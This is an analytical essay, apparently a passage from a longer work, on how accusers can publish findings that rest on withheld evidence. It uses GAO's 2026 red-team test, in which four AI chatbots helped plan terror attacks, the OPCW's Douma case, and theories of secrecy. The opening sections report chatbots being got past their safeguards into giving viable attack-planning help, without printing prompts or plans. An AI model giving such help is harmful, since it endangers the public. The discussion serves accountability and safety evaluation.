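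Investigators put the plans together from the AI platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

GAO then asked experts which parts of the plans it could safely check, and checked them through research, site visits and interviews. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) that a bomb squad commander had read the instructions and confirmed they would work. GAO called the plans "largely viable". But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO assessed only whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. GAO also modified some checks for safety and did not test every instruction.

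The checks also found that one plan's date did not match a scheduled event, and that others included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. Walsh told Cybernews that the two bombing plans were "free of hallucinations". This seems to conflict with the wrong date, because GAO's results table shows that only platforms A and B suggested exact dates. Readers can notice the conflict only because GAO published the plans' errors as well as their successes.

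### What GAO withheld

GAO withheld its prompts, the techniques that got around the safeguards, the most dangerous instructions and the key showing which letter stood for which platform. It also re-created one platform's timeline with parts blacked out, modified an image from another and replaced a map with a simulation. GAO labelled all three as changed. Such labels are especially important for altered pictures, which look complete, whereas a black bar shows that something is missing.

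GAO had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish the research at all, according to Walsh, who thought staying silent would be like "putting your head in the sand".

Withholding the prompts and instructions is easy to justify because they are hazardous evidence. The case for withholding which platform produced which result is weaker. IBTimes UK reports that GAO worried about helping others reproduce the experiments. Linking each platform to its result might show an attacker where to start, but all four platforms had failed, and the companies had had months to improve their safeguards. Fairness is a better reason, because the platforms faced different scenarios and readers would probably have ranked them on results that are not comparable.

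Anonymity also does less damage here than usual, because GAO named all four products and said that all four had provided usable information. If only three had, readers would have known only that each company had a 75 per cent chance of being among them, and nobody could have based a finding on that. But GAO's summary does not identify the model versions, and Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models.

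Readers can identify the AI systems behind the letters if other documents contain matching details. For instance, OpenAI's reply concerned 325 responses, so if a finding listed the number of responses beside each letter, readers could work out which letter was ChatGPT. An accuser should therefore read the companies' replies before deciding what to leave in.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots and published the results by name. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. The figure was 100 per cent for Perplexity and 97 per cent for Meta AI, while Claude discouraged users in 76 per cent of its responses. Because the results are named, customers can act on them and companies can dispute them. GAO tested each platform only once, so adding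 names would not have produced a fair ranking.

### Which objections came from the redactions?

GAO printed the four companies' replies in its report. If a critic could still make an objection after reading the unredacted file, the fault is in the design of the tests rather than in the redactions.

| Objection | GAO's position | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| There was no comparison with an ordinary internet search (Anthropic) | A controlled comparison would be useful, but measuring any gain in speed was outside the study's scope | Design |
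| Readers cannot tell what ChatGPT contributed and what the investigators did (OpenAI) | The methodology gives more information, and ChatGPT did eventually provide information that an attacker could use | Both |
| There were too few trials (Anthropic) | GAO agreed | Design |
| Anthropic needs more detail to reproduce the results (Anthropic) | GAO withheld the prompts and techniques in case others repeated the tests | Redaction |

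The missing comparison is the most serious of these objections. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that without a baseline, GAO had no measure of uplift. GAO's answer would be adequate if it had claimed only that the platforms gave dangerous information, but it also made a claim about uplift. In the online summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO accepts that the information "wasn't new" and says that the platforms turned it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". To support that claim, GAO would have needed to compare the results with those of a group working without AI, and even unredacted transcripts could not provide that comparison.

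OpenAI's objection is harder to attribute to the redactions alone, because the investigators chose to mix their own knowledge with the model's answers when they assembled the plans. Someone with the full transcripts could still separate much of it, but the redactions keep the public from doing so. GAO could have reduced the problem without publishing anything dangerous by labeling each step of a plan as coming from the model, the investigators or an outside source, and reporting the totals.

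FedScoop reports that OpenAI also admitted that three of the responses fell short of its policies, apparently out of the 325 it reviewed. That is less than 1 per cent, but a persistent attacker needs only those three. The admission supports GAO better than most of what GAO published, because it comes from the accused and readers don't have to trust GAO's account of the transcripts. If OpenAI's count is right, though, most of the ChatGPT plan must have come from the investigators or from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable. Those answers could each be harmless and still form a dangerous plan when put together.

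OpenAI said its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the requests behind those three responses. This is weak evidence about whether the original finding was right, because GAO's report includes no outside verification of the claim and the claim concerns a different model.

One well-documented success proves that a platform can produce such information, but it is almost no evidence of how often the platform does so. For a single platform, one success in one test is statistically consistent with a success rate anywhere from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Even if all four tests are treated as repeats of the same experiment, which they were not, four successes are consistent with a rate as low as 40 per cent. GAO avoided this problem by making no claim about rates.

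Anthropic's request for details is different, because GAO could have provided them privately. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked for "any additional detail" that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. The word "additional" suggests that GAO had already shared some detail. OpenAI evidently had the requests GAO made to ChatGPT, since it could run them again.

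GAO's fear of imitators is a good reason to keep the prompts from the public, but Anthropic needs them to fix the weakness. GAO's *Investigative Operations*, an older account of its covert work, describes a "corrective action briefing" where investigators told the tested organisation what they had done, shared the results and suggested remedies when needed. An AI company should get the same briefing, including the transcripts of its model's answers, before the finding comes out.

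SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company considers lower risk than free or foreign ones. If its moderation is looser for such accounts, the results may not apply to others, which is another limit of the design. A published finding can state the account type without revealing anything hazardous or proprietary.

### Saying what is missing, and why

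California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, has the clearest legal rule on redactions. Large developers must publish certain safety documents, but may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

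The rule applies to companies' own documents, but an accuser could follow it too. Instead of "Removed for security reasons", the accuser could write "We removed the wording of 41 prompts, because other users could reuse it", so that readers know what kind of thing is missing and why. A label at each gap, such as "hazard", "trade secret" or "source", would also show which parts of the argument depend on secret evidence, much as the WTO's two symbols did in the Boeing case.

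SB 53 does not require an independent check of the redactions or a statement about whether the missing parts could change the conclusion. A company could accurately describe a passage it removed and still leave readers with the wrong impression of the whole document. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but someone has to see the full text to prove that a statement was misleading.

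The accuser also needs to decide which parts of the finding are most important to keep. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025, is useful for this, although they wrote it for companies reporting their own tests of chemical and biological dangers. They consulted 23 experts about what readers need to know to judge such a test. The standard covers how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers built it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, the scores, the human baseline, and the reasoning from scores to conclusion.

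Very little of this is hazardous. The number of attempts, the number of refusals, the model version and the experts' qualifications would not help anyone build a weapon. If readers need to see a question, the accuser can publish a harmless one of the same type instead. An accuser who redacts most of what STREAM asks for has probably redacted too much. If nobody collected the information, as with GAO's missing baseline, the accuser should say that, so readers don't assume it was withheld.

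Refusals deserve particular attention because leaving them out favours the accuser. According to FedScoop, Walsh described GAO's discussions with one company about more than 300 of the agency's prompts. The company said about a third got benign answers, a third got refusals and a third were redirected to something less harmful. Walsh replied that the company was almost "showing off" its safeguards, and that GAO had still obtained what it was after. Both points are fair, and readers need the counts to weigh them.

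### Who checks the removals

A reviewer can compare the published version with the original, which the public can't do, and say whether every removal was necessary. The reviewer can also say whether anything in the removed passages weakens the conclusion or helps the accused. GAO's summary doesn't name any outsider who did either for its report.

AI companies have begun to use such reviewers for their own documents. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, provides for outside experts to read some of its risk reports with few or no redactions and publish their assessments. METR's opinion of one such report carried more weight because METR had read a private version.

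Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers still had to take much of METR's October assessment on trust. But METR was able to say so, and that disclosure is valuable in itself. Whoever controls the redactions should not be able to remove the reviewer's opinion of them.

It would also help if reviewers quantified how much the missing evidence matters. They could record their confidence that a breach occurred after reading the redacted version, and again after reading the full file. If their confidence rose from 70 to 95 per cent, the odds would rise from about 2.3 to 1 to 19 to 1, meaning the secret evidence had multiplied the odds by about eight. A reader who trusts the reviewers can accept the 95 per cent figure, while a government that doesn't can rely on its own reading of the public evidence.

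If reviewers become less confident in the breach after seeing the removed parts, the accuser has removed something that helps the accused, and must either restore it or summarise it. If the public version alone would leave reviewers only 20 per cent confident, nearly the whole case depends on trust, so the accuser should look for safer evidence before publishing. These percentages are only judgements, and some reviewers will be overconfident, so the finding should give each reviewer's figures as well as the average.

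The accuser should not choose either reviewer on its own, for the same reason it should not choose the whole panel. Both reviewers need access to the sealed originals.

### A model text

In this fictional finding about Corvid 3, the panel publishes the failures along with the successes and explains why it removed each part. All the figures are invented.

> We find that Corvid 3, version 3.2, crossed the limit in Article 4, which forbids systems that substantially increase a person's ability to make such weapons. Between 3 and 14 March, with Halden's public filters on, a tester posing as a novice obtained real help with a weapon from the model. In 4,096 preregistered attempts, it refused 3,301 times, gave harmless answers 754 times and gave usable help 41 times. Three scientists judged those 41 answers separately, and the tester supplied none of the steps on which they relied. We measured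 uplift with a harmless task that needs the same skills. Of 100 novices with internet access and Corvid 3, 24 succeeded, compared with 8 of 100 with internet access alone, a difference of 16 percentage points (95 per cent interval: 6 to 26). We removed the prompts and the 41 answers because they could help someone make a weapon, and the design of Halden's filters because it is a trade secret. No intelligence report counts towards this finding. Two of Halden's engineers read the prompts and answers before we decided. Halden disputes the uplift result, and we print its reply in full below. We voted 5 to 0 on the model's identity, what it produced and whether the output works, and 4 to 1 on uplift and on the breach of Article 4. Two reviewers, acceptable to both Halden and the accusing government, compared this text with the full finding and agree that each removal was necessary and that nothing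 removed contradicts our conclusion. Their confidence in the breach was 65 and 75 per cent from this text alone, and 94 and 96 per cent after they read the full file. This finding applies only to version 3.2 with the filters of March, and it does not show that anyone has made a weapon with the model's help. We published a hash of the sealed record on 15 March, and the reviewers will reconsider every removal in two years.

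## When inspectors dispute their own organisation's finding on Douma

In the invented finding on Corvid 3, the panel published its 4 to 1 vote on uplift beside its conclusion. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) did not publish the disagreement among its inspectors about an attack in Douma, a town near Damascus. Readers learned of it from leaked documents, and some still believe that the organisation covered up a hoax. The evidence now points fairly strongly to a chlorine attack by the Syrian air force, but the OPCW's treatment of the inspectors made that conclusion harder to believe.

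### One team for the facts, another for the blame

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria. The mission had no power to identify the perpetrators. A joint team of the OPCW and the United Nations had that job until late 2017, when its mandate ended because Russia had vetoed its renewal. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself, and a new Investigation and Identification Team began work a year later.

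This attribution team investigates cases where the mission has found that someone used or probably used a chemical weapon. It can say who did it, but it is not a court, and only the OPCW's member governments can decide whether a state has broken the treaty.

### From the attack to the leaks

On 7 April 2018, Syrian forces were attacking Douma, the last rebel-held part of the eastern Ghouta district, when reports of a chemical attack began to spread. The rebels negotiated their surrender the next morning. A week after the attack, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response.

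Inspectors reached the first of the two buildings on 21 April and the second on 25 April, when Russian military police were in charge of security. More than 40 people had reportedly died in the first building, where a yellow gas cylinder lay on the roof terrace. In the second, a similar cylinder lay on a bed near a hole in the ceiling.

Brendan Whelan, a chemist on the mission, wrote most of a long draft report. Managers prepared a shorter version, and in June 2018 he complained by email that it overstated the evidence for chlorine. Among other things, the shorter version left out that some of the relevant chemicals were present only in parts per billion. The interim report published in July was more cautious. By then, laboratories had tested only 29 of 129 samples and found possible signs of chlorine but no nerve agent, according to al-bab's *OPCW finds possible use of chlorine, no evidence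 of sarin, in Douma* (2018).

The mission published its final report on 1 March 2019, six months after Whelan's contract ended. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon, and said the gas may have come from the cylinders.

In May, a group of academics who doubted the attack published an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer who had helped the mission in Syria. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Hand placement would suggest that rebels had staged the scene.

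WikiLeaks began publishing more documents in November, including Whelan's draft, his email and notes of a meeting with toxicologists. In one message, a senior official told staff to remove Henderson's assessment from a secure archive, along with all traces of its delivery.

The Director-General, Fernando Arias, had already ordered an inquiry into the leaks. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson and Whelan Inspectors A and B. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people and found that Henderson had defied instructions by asking university professors to help with his study, and had given them a USB drive containing highly protected files. Whelan had discussed secret evidence with colleagues who had no need to know it. Neither man cooperated, and the investigators could not establish who had leaked the assessment.

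The inquiry was about secrecy, so it did not test whether either inspector was right. Arias nevertheless told member states that their conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". His best argument was that neither inspector had seen most of the evidence from the mission's last seven months, which included the opinions of three independent engineering experts. But both had already signed secrecy agreements, so the mission could have shown them that evidence and asked whether it changed their minds.

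### The attribution report of 2023

The OPCW (2023) published its attribution team's conclusions on 27 January 2023 as document S/2125/2023. The team had reviewed more than 19,000 files, statements from 66 witnesses and data on 70 samples, and had consulted ten outside experts. It concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter from the Dumayr base had dropped both cylinders between 19.10 and 19.40. Gas from the cylinder on the roof killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. The other cylinder leaked slowly, and its gas mildly affected the first people to arrive.

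The team's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds", which it defines as a sufficient and reliable body of information. Fact-finding bodies commonly use this standard, which is lower than the one for a criminal conviction and allows some doubt.

Syria never let the team visit the buildings. In 2018 it told the OPCW that it was keeping the cylinders in a secure place, but in July 2021 it reported that they had been destroyed, so nobody can measure them again.

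### The dissenters' claims and the team's answers

Henderson's case depended on the cylinders and the holes. He could not explain how the bedroom cylinder had passed through the ceiling with its valve intact and its fins bent as they were. He also suggested a shell had made the hole in the roof terrace, partly because nearby roofs had similar holes. The mission had rejected that explanation because it saw none of the fragment damage an explosion normally causes, but Henderson thought he could see some.

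The attribution team consulted trajectory specialists who had not worked on the case, and simulated almost 80,000 trajectories. Two outside institutions ran drop trials with cylinders. The team also considered whether someone could have launched the cylinders from the ground or dropped them from a neighbouring building. This was far more thorough than Henderson's study. But the simulations could all be wrong if they share a mistaken assumption about, for example, the strength of the concrete, and outsiders do not have everything they need to rerun them.

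On the chemistry, Whelan argued that the amounts of trichlorophenols, a group of compounds that chlorine can produce, were no higher than in the natural environment. The team responded by focusing on chlorinated compounds that do not occur naturally. Bleach could also produce some of these, so a hoaxer might have spread it there. But the team explained that concentrated gas can add more chlorine to a molecule than bleach does, and can soak into plastic, dried paint and synthetic fabric, which bleach cannot easily do.

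The team analysed two more samples from the first building, a copper wire that the OPCW had stored since May 2018 and a piece of concrete that a third party had collected the day after the attack. The wire is the better evidence because the team had to reconstruct who had held the concrete before a laboratory received it in July.

The most serious complaint is that the final report did not mention the German military toxicologists whom the mission consulted about the deaths in June 2018. They thought that the victims' rapid collapse, their failure to escape and the foam around their mouths did not fit chlorine. Mate, whose article *‘Highly Protected’* strongly supports the dissenters, says that the OPCW acknowledged the omission during a later legal case. Whelan thinks that including the opinion would have reversed the report's conclusion. That is doubtful, because the mission had already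 said that it could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical, and it relied mainly on other evidence.

The attribution team consulted a new toxicologist and used two independent models of how the gas spread. It concluded that the symptoms were broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. According to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*, Arias told the UN Security Council that some residents knew the gas was heavier than air, so they went upstairs, which took them closer to the leaking cylinder. This helps explain why people did not escape. Mate objects that the toxicologist assessed only witnesses' accounts and did not address the foam visible in the videos. If he is right, the team only partly answered the Germans' opinion.

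Critics also complained in the *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* that the mission had merged all the witnesses' accounts into one and ignored explanations other than a chemical attack. The attribution team did consider alternatives, including that rebels had brought bodies from elsewhere and contaminated the rooms. It asked Syria and Russia for evidence of staging but received nothing concrete.

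### What a reader can check

| Part of the case | What readers can examine | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| How the cylinders arrived | Photographs and videos of both scenes | The experts' identities and full working papers |
| Chlorine | The chemical reasoning, and where and when the mission took samples | The laboratories' raw data |
| Cause of death | Videos of the victims | The toxicologist's full opinion and most of the witness evidence |
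| The helicopter | The course of the offensive, from public reports | Some of the flight observations and the insiders' accounts |
| Staging | Syria's and Russia's public claims, and the team's requests for evidence | Whatever governments told the team in private |

In 2018 *The New York Times* and Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, used public videos and photographs to build a digital model of the first building, and concluded that the cylinder had fallen from the air. But they relied on many of the same images as the inspectors, so a staged scene could have misled them too.

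The OPCW had a strong reason to hide witnesses' names, because the team received reliable reports that medical workers and others had been threatened. That reason does not justify hiding the assumptions behind a simulation or the amount of a chemical in a piece of concrete. Some of the redaction was also careless. The team blacked out a Syrian general's name in several places but left his surname in one sentence.

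### Russia, Syria and the West

Within two days of the attack, Russia said it had found no trace of chemical weapons. It later said that the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, had staged the scene. It refused to help the attribution team, arguing that OPCW members had no right to create it. The Syrian government of the time also denied the attack, and argued that using chemical weapons would have been pointless when it was already winning. The OPCW (2019) published replies to both governments' technical comments on the mission's report, which was a better way to handle criticism than the one it used with its own staff.

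Germany and the three Western governments that had bombed Syria welcomed the 2023 report. The three had bombed before any inspector reached the buildings, so a finding that no chemical attack had happened would have embarrassed them badly. Each side therefore had reasons to prefer a particular answer, and neither side's support for a finding is much evidence that it is correct.

Syria's government fell in December 2024, and its successor has been far more open. It says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages, arranged interviews with witnesses and opened sites that inspectors could not enter before, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). In May 2026, with the new government's support, the OPCW found a large quantity of chemical weapons that the old government had never declared.

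The attribution team has also found that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026). These discoveries make the old government's denials harder to believe, but they are not direct evidence about Douma. As of late November 2026, there is no public sign that inspectors have returned to the two buildings.

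Evidence from the new government will not convince everyone either. Raed al-Saleh, who led its delegation to the OPCW in November, used to run the White Helmets, which Russia accuses of faking the attack. Flight logs from Dumayr or testimony from its pilots would be more persuasive than further arguments about the photographs, if inspectors could check them against records from other sources.

### Rules for a split panel

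If the dissenter on the Corvid panel thinks the harmless task was too easy to stand in for weapons work, she should write down her reasons before the panel publishes, and the majority should answer each of them in the finding. Henderson's assessment was dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report, which left almost no time for a proper reply. The panel could finish its draft three weeks early and invite objections from everyone who had worked on the evidence. A rule that let only voting members object would have excluded Henderson, who was not formally part of the mission. Anyone who objects should also see the latest evidence, so that the majority cannot dismiss them as uninformed.

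Hiding the dissent might not stop the accused from making the same argument, though Halden would certainly quote it if it were published. Al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) notes that Russia sent the OPCW a letter about the cylinders on 26 April 2019, with points very similar to Henderson's, more than two weeks before his assessment appeared online. Secrecy also makes readers suspect more dissent than they can see. If one in four hidden objections leaks, a single leak suggests about three others remain hidden.

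A government's nominee might use objections to delay a finding. The panel can prevent this by limiting the length of objections and publishing on the planned date whether or not everyone agrees.

The dissenter also needs someone outside the panel to turn to. Whelan wrote to the Director-General, Arias, twice in the spring of 2019. Arias replied in June by reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement, according to Whelan (2026). That August, Whelan asked two former colleagues to help him raise his concerns, and Arias's chief of cabinet told them the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". The chief of cabinet had been France's representative at the OPCW when France bombed Syria, which Whelan considered a conflict of interest. The leak inquiry later cited one of Whelan's letters as a sign that he wanted influence over the investigation.

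Whelan challenged his punishment at a tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. It ruled in his favour in late 2025 and awarded him €20,000 in damages. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges. The tribunal did not decide whether Whelan was right about Douma, though some of his supporters treat the ruling as proof that he was. No outside body with access to the full file appears to have ruled on the scientific dispute. The attribution team that re-examined the evidence is part of the OPCW.

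For Corvid 3, the outside reviewers who check the redactions could also say whether the majority responded to the dissenter's reasons, and whether even the full finding left out evidence supporting those reasons. They should not decide the whole case again, because then the losing side would always ask for a review. A month would be a reasonable deadline.

Publishing the method lets others test the dissent. Because the uplift trial used a harmless task, the panel can release its instructions, scoring rules and anonymised results. A laboratory that shares the dissenter's doubts can then repeat the trial with a harder task. If she instead doubted that the model's 41 dangerous answers would work, only cleared experts could check. The panel could still publish how its scientists marked the answers, what they counted as a serious mistake and how often they disagreed.

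A leak from an AI panel could be much more harmful than the Douma leaks, because it might include a weapon plan. Henderson gave secret files to outsiders because he wanted engineers to help with his study. A panel member who doubted her colleagues might be equally tempted to send a few of the model's answers to a friend with the right expertise. The panel should give her a list of cleared outside experts she can consult without the chair's permission, and guarantee that nobody will punish her for consulting them or going to the reviewers. It can then fairly punish anyone who leaks hazardous evidence. After its own inquiry, the OPCW announced more secrecy training, yearly declarations by staff and a review of its confidentiality rules, but no new way for inspectors to raise a scientific disagreement.

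## Whether a finding on undisclosed evidence can be legitimate

The OPCW was probably right that chlorine killed people in Douma, but it gave readers a reason to doubt the finding by hiding its inspectors' dissent. There are therefore three separate questions about a finding: whether it is true, whether the people and governments bound by it have good reason to accept it, and whether they will accept it.

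Legitimacy is mainly about whether people have good reason to accept a finding, and neither belief nor obedience proves that they do. In February 2003, Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Many Americans believed him, but the claim relied on an unnamed informant who later admitted lying. People also comply with decisions they reject, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5.

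Two versions of the Corvid case help test the arguments. In one, the panel withholds the model's 41 usable answers about a weapon. In the other, it withholds a memo showing that the accusing government's own institute had tested Corvid 3 a month earlier and called it safe. The memo would not help anyone build a weapon, but it would embarrass the government, and Halden would want to quote it.

### The case against secret evidence

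Immanuel Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if their maxim, the principle behind them, is "incompatible with publicity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test allows some secrets because it applies to the principle, not to each act. For example, police can announce that they carry out surprise raids even though they can't announce the date of a raid on the mafia.

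Under Kant's test, the panel may withhold the answers because it could openly say that it withholds weapon plans and lets experts from both sides read them. It may not withhold the memo, because nobody would believe its warnings if it admitted to calling evidence dangerous whenever the evidence embarrasses a government.

But officials can often pass the test by describing their principle vaguely. "We withhold evidence when security requires it" could cover both the answers and the memo. The principle has to state which harm the panel wants to prevent, who may read the evidence and for how long. A policy can also pass the test and still be unjust. A government that nobody can resist could announce that it punishes companies on secret evidence and still carry out the punishments.

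The American political philosopher John Rawls set a more demanding standard in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that citizens should know the basic rules of their society, know that others accept them, and be able to find out the justification for them. He also argued that, on fundamental questions, people who hold power should give reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept. A panel that says only "We have seen the file" has not given such a reason. But Rawls was writing about the constitution and main institutions of one society, not about the evidence in individual cases. His argument strongly supports publishing the panel's rules and standard of proof, but gives much weaker support to publishing the 41 answers.

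The most practical objection to secret evidence is that outsiders cannot correct mistakes in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel makes 100 findings and 10 are wrong. If it published all the evidence, outside critics might catch six of the mistakes. If it instead showed the evidence only to the accused's engineers and an independent reviewer, they might catch five. Publication would then correct only one more mistake, but it would also release 100 weapon plans. The objection therefore supports letting opponents read hazardous evidence much more strongly than it supports publishing it. Publishing evidence that is only embarrassing does not create this danger, so in those cases the panel should want the additional correction too.

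### The case for it

Publishing the plan could enable an attack that kills thousands of people, while a mistaken finding would lose Halden money and damage its reputation, which a later correction could partly repair. The two harms are closer in size when the accused is a state, because another government might use the mistaken finding to justify force. This argument for secrecy doesn't apply to the memo.

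The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick went much further in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought that secrecy could make some acts right that would be wrong if done openly, and that people who held this opinion should keep it fairly secret too. A panel that followed him might withhold the weapon plan and not disclose that it had withheld anything. This would be a bad policy for an inspectorate because after one leak, readers would suspect gaps in all its other findings.

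A better argument is that people already delegate decisions to others who see evidence they don't. Medicines regulators read confidential company data, and juries deliberate in private. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* connects secret uses of power to the content-independence of authority, the idea that a legitimate authority's decision gives people a reason to comply because of who made it, whether or not they agree with it.

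That only helps if people can tell whether the authority deserves their trust. Patients eventually find out whether an approved drug is harmful, but a finding about a weapon plan may never be tested this way, because nobody will try the plan if the secrecy works. A panel could earn trust by judging practice cases with known answers and publishing how often it was wrong. If the panel hid the memo and someone leaked it, outsiders would have direct evidence that the panel was untrustworthy.

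### Secret evidence under public rules

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, took a position between these two. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), he argues that democracy requires publicity, but some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew the details. He concludes that a policy or process may be kept secret only if the decision to keep it secret is public. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), he and Amy Gutmann had argued that citizens or their accountable representatives must be able to debate the reasons for a secret, even if they can't debate its content.

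For the Corvid panel, this means publishing the rules on withholding evidence before there is a case, and getting open agreement from the governments that will be bound by them. The panel should then state in its finding that it withheld 41 answers, and cite the rule that allowed it. Governments debating the rules openly would probably accept one that permitted withholding weapon plans, but not one that permitted withholding embarrassing memos.

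In 2010, the legal scholar David Pozen distinguished shallow secrets, which outsiders know exist, from deep secrets, which they don't suspect. The 41 answers are a shallow secret, so Halden and other governments can ask for a reviewer to read them. The memo will be a deep secret if the panel never mentions it, and nobody will know to ask for a review of it.

Intelligence tips are harder to fit into this scheme, since admitting that a tip exists may expose the informant. American agencies sometimes give a "Glomar response", neither confirming nor denying that a record exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this can pass Kant's test if people have publicly debated the grounds for such replies and procedural checks are in place. An inspectorate could adopt a general rule of never saying whether it received a tip, as long as it never counts a tip towards a finding.

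Thompson's solution has three difficulties. Public rules don't stop an official from stamping the memo "hazardous", so someone outside still has to check the stamp against the document. A rule that a majority openly agreed to can still be unfair to the accused, who still needs a gist of the evidence. And states have no shared electorate that could agree to the rules. If Halden's home government never joined the treaty, the accuser can say that the rules were public, but not that Halden's side had accepted them.

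### Do people accept what they can't check?

Experiments on procedural fairness suggest that people accept decisions more readily if they have had a chance to speak. In a 1990 study by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, 179 students worked on a task for which an experimenter set a target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. A hearing will therefore probably make a finding more acceptable to Halden, but a sham hearing held after the panel has decided might do so too.

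The psychologist Tom Tyler found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, whether or not they liked the result. The cause is less certain than in an experiment, because people who already trust the police may judge their own treatment more favorably.

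Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues (2014) tested how openness affects acceptance of a decision, using fictional accounts of decisions by representatives in schools. Decision-makers who met behind closed doors gained acceptance by carefully explaining their decision afterwards. Open meetings gained more acceptance only if the discussion came close to an ideal exchange of arguments. This supports publishing a panel's reasons even when it can't publish its evidence, although a school decision has much lower stakes and involves no secret evidence.

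Secrecy can even make a claim more persuasive. In three experiments published in 2014, Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd found that people gave secret information more weight than public information when judging foreign policy, and rated the same information more highly when the researchers labelled it secret. A finding could therefore be popular because it sounds classified, so its popularity would not show how well the panel had done its work.

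Accusations of cyberattacks are a closer parallel to AI accusations, because the public rarely sees the best evidence of who was responsible. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2022) reports two survey experiments on how endorsements from partisan figures, intelligence agencies and independent organisations affect Americans' confidence in such claims. The surveys showed polarisation, particularly over the threat from Russia. Leal and Musgrave used the experiments to examine whether people sincerely held these views or were just cheering for their side.

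Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a survey in which Shandler and his collaborators gave 2,025 people scenarios of attacks on the United States and asked how the country should retaliate. In one scenario, intelligence sources might be 70 per cent certain that China was responsible. The survey measures what response people favour at a stated level of certainty, but not whether they would believe the statement, which is the problem for a reader of a secret finding.

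These results apply only partly to AI. The respondents were members of the public who lost nothing if they were wrong, while governments have their own intelligence services, alliances and trade interests. Americans also have settled opinions about Russia and China, but probably few about whether a particular model gave real help with a weapon. The partisan effect might therefore be weaker for Halden, unless its chief executive were already a political figure.

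Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing each person one of four versions of the Corvid finding. The first would give only the conclusion. The second would add the secrecy rules, the third would also state that Halden's engineers had read the evidence, and the fourth would add the dissenting vote to all of that. With 500 people in each group, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a nine-point difference in belief between any two versions.

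### What governments do about cyberattacks

If the accuser briefs them privately, governments sometimes act on evidence that the public can't see. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned in England in March 2018, Britain shared intelligence with its allies. More than 20 countries expelled Russian officials that month, before the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had confirmed which poison was used. Most of these countries were British allies, so the expulsions are better evidence that allies trust each other's intelligence than that a sceptical government would trust it. Austria, which is in the EU but neutral, expelled nobody.

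An accusation based on partly undisclosed evidence can later be supported in public, as happened after the hacking of Sony Pictures. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea but said it could not publish all its evidence without exposing sources and methods. Several security specialists were unconvinced. In 2018 the Justice Department published a 179-page criminal complaint that traced e-mail accounts and shared computer code in detail. This let outsiders check much of the reasoning, but the United States had imposed sanctions over three years earlier.

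Governments don't follow a common standard for public accusations about cyber operations. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared countries' practices on 13 parameters and found that governments variously use political statements, technical reports, criminal cases and sanctions. The choice affects how much a reader learns, since an American criminal complaint has to set out facts and a press statement doesn't.

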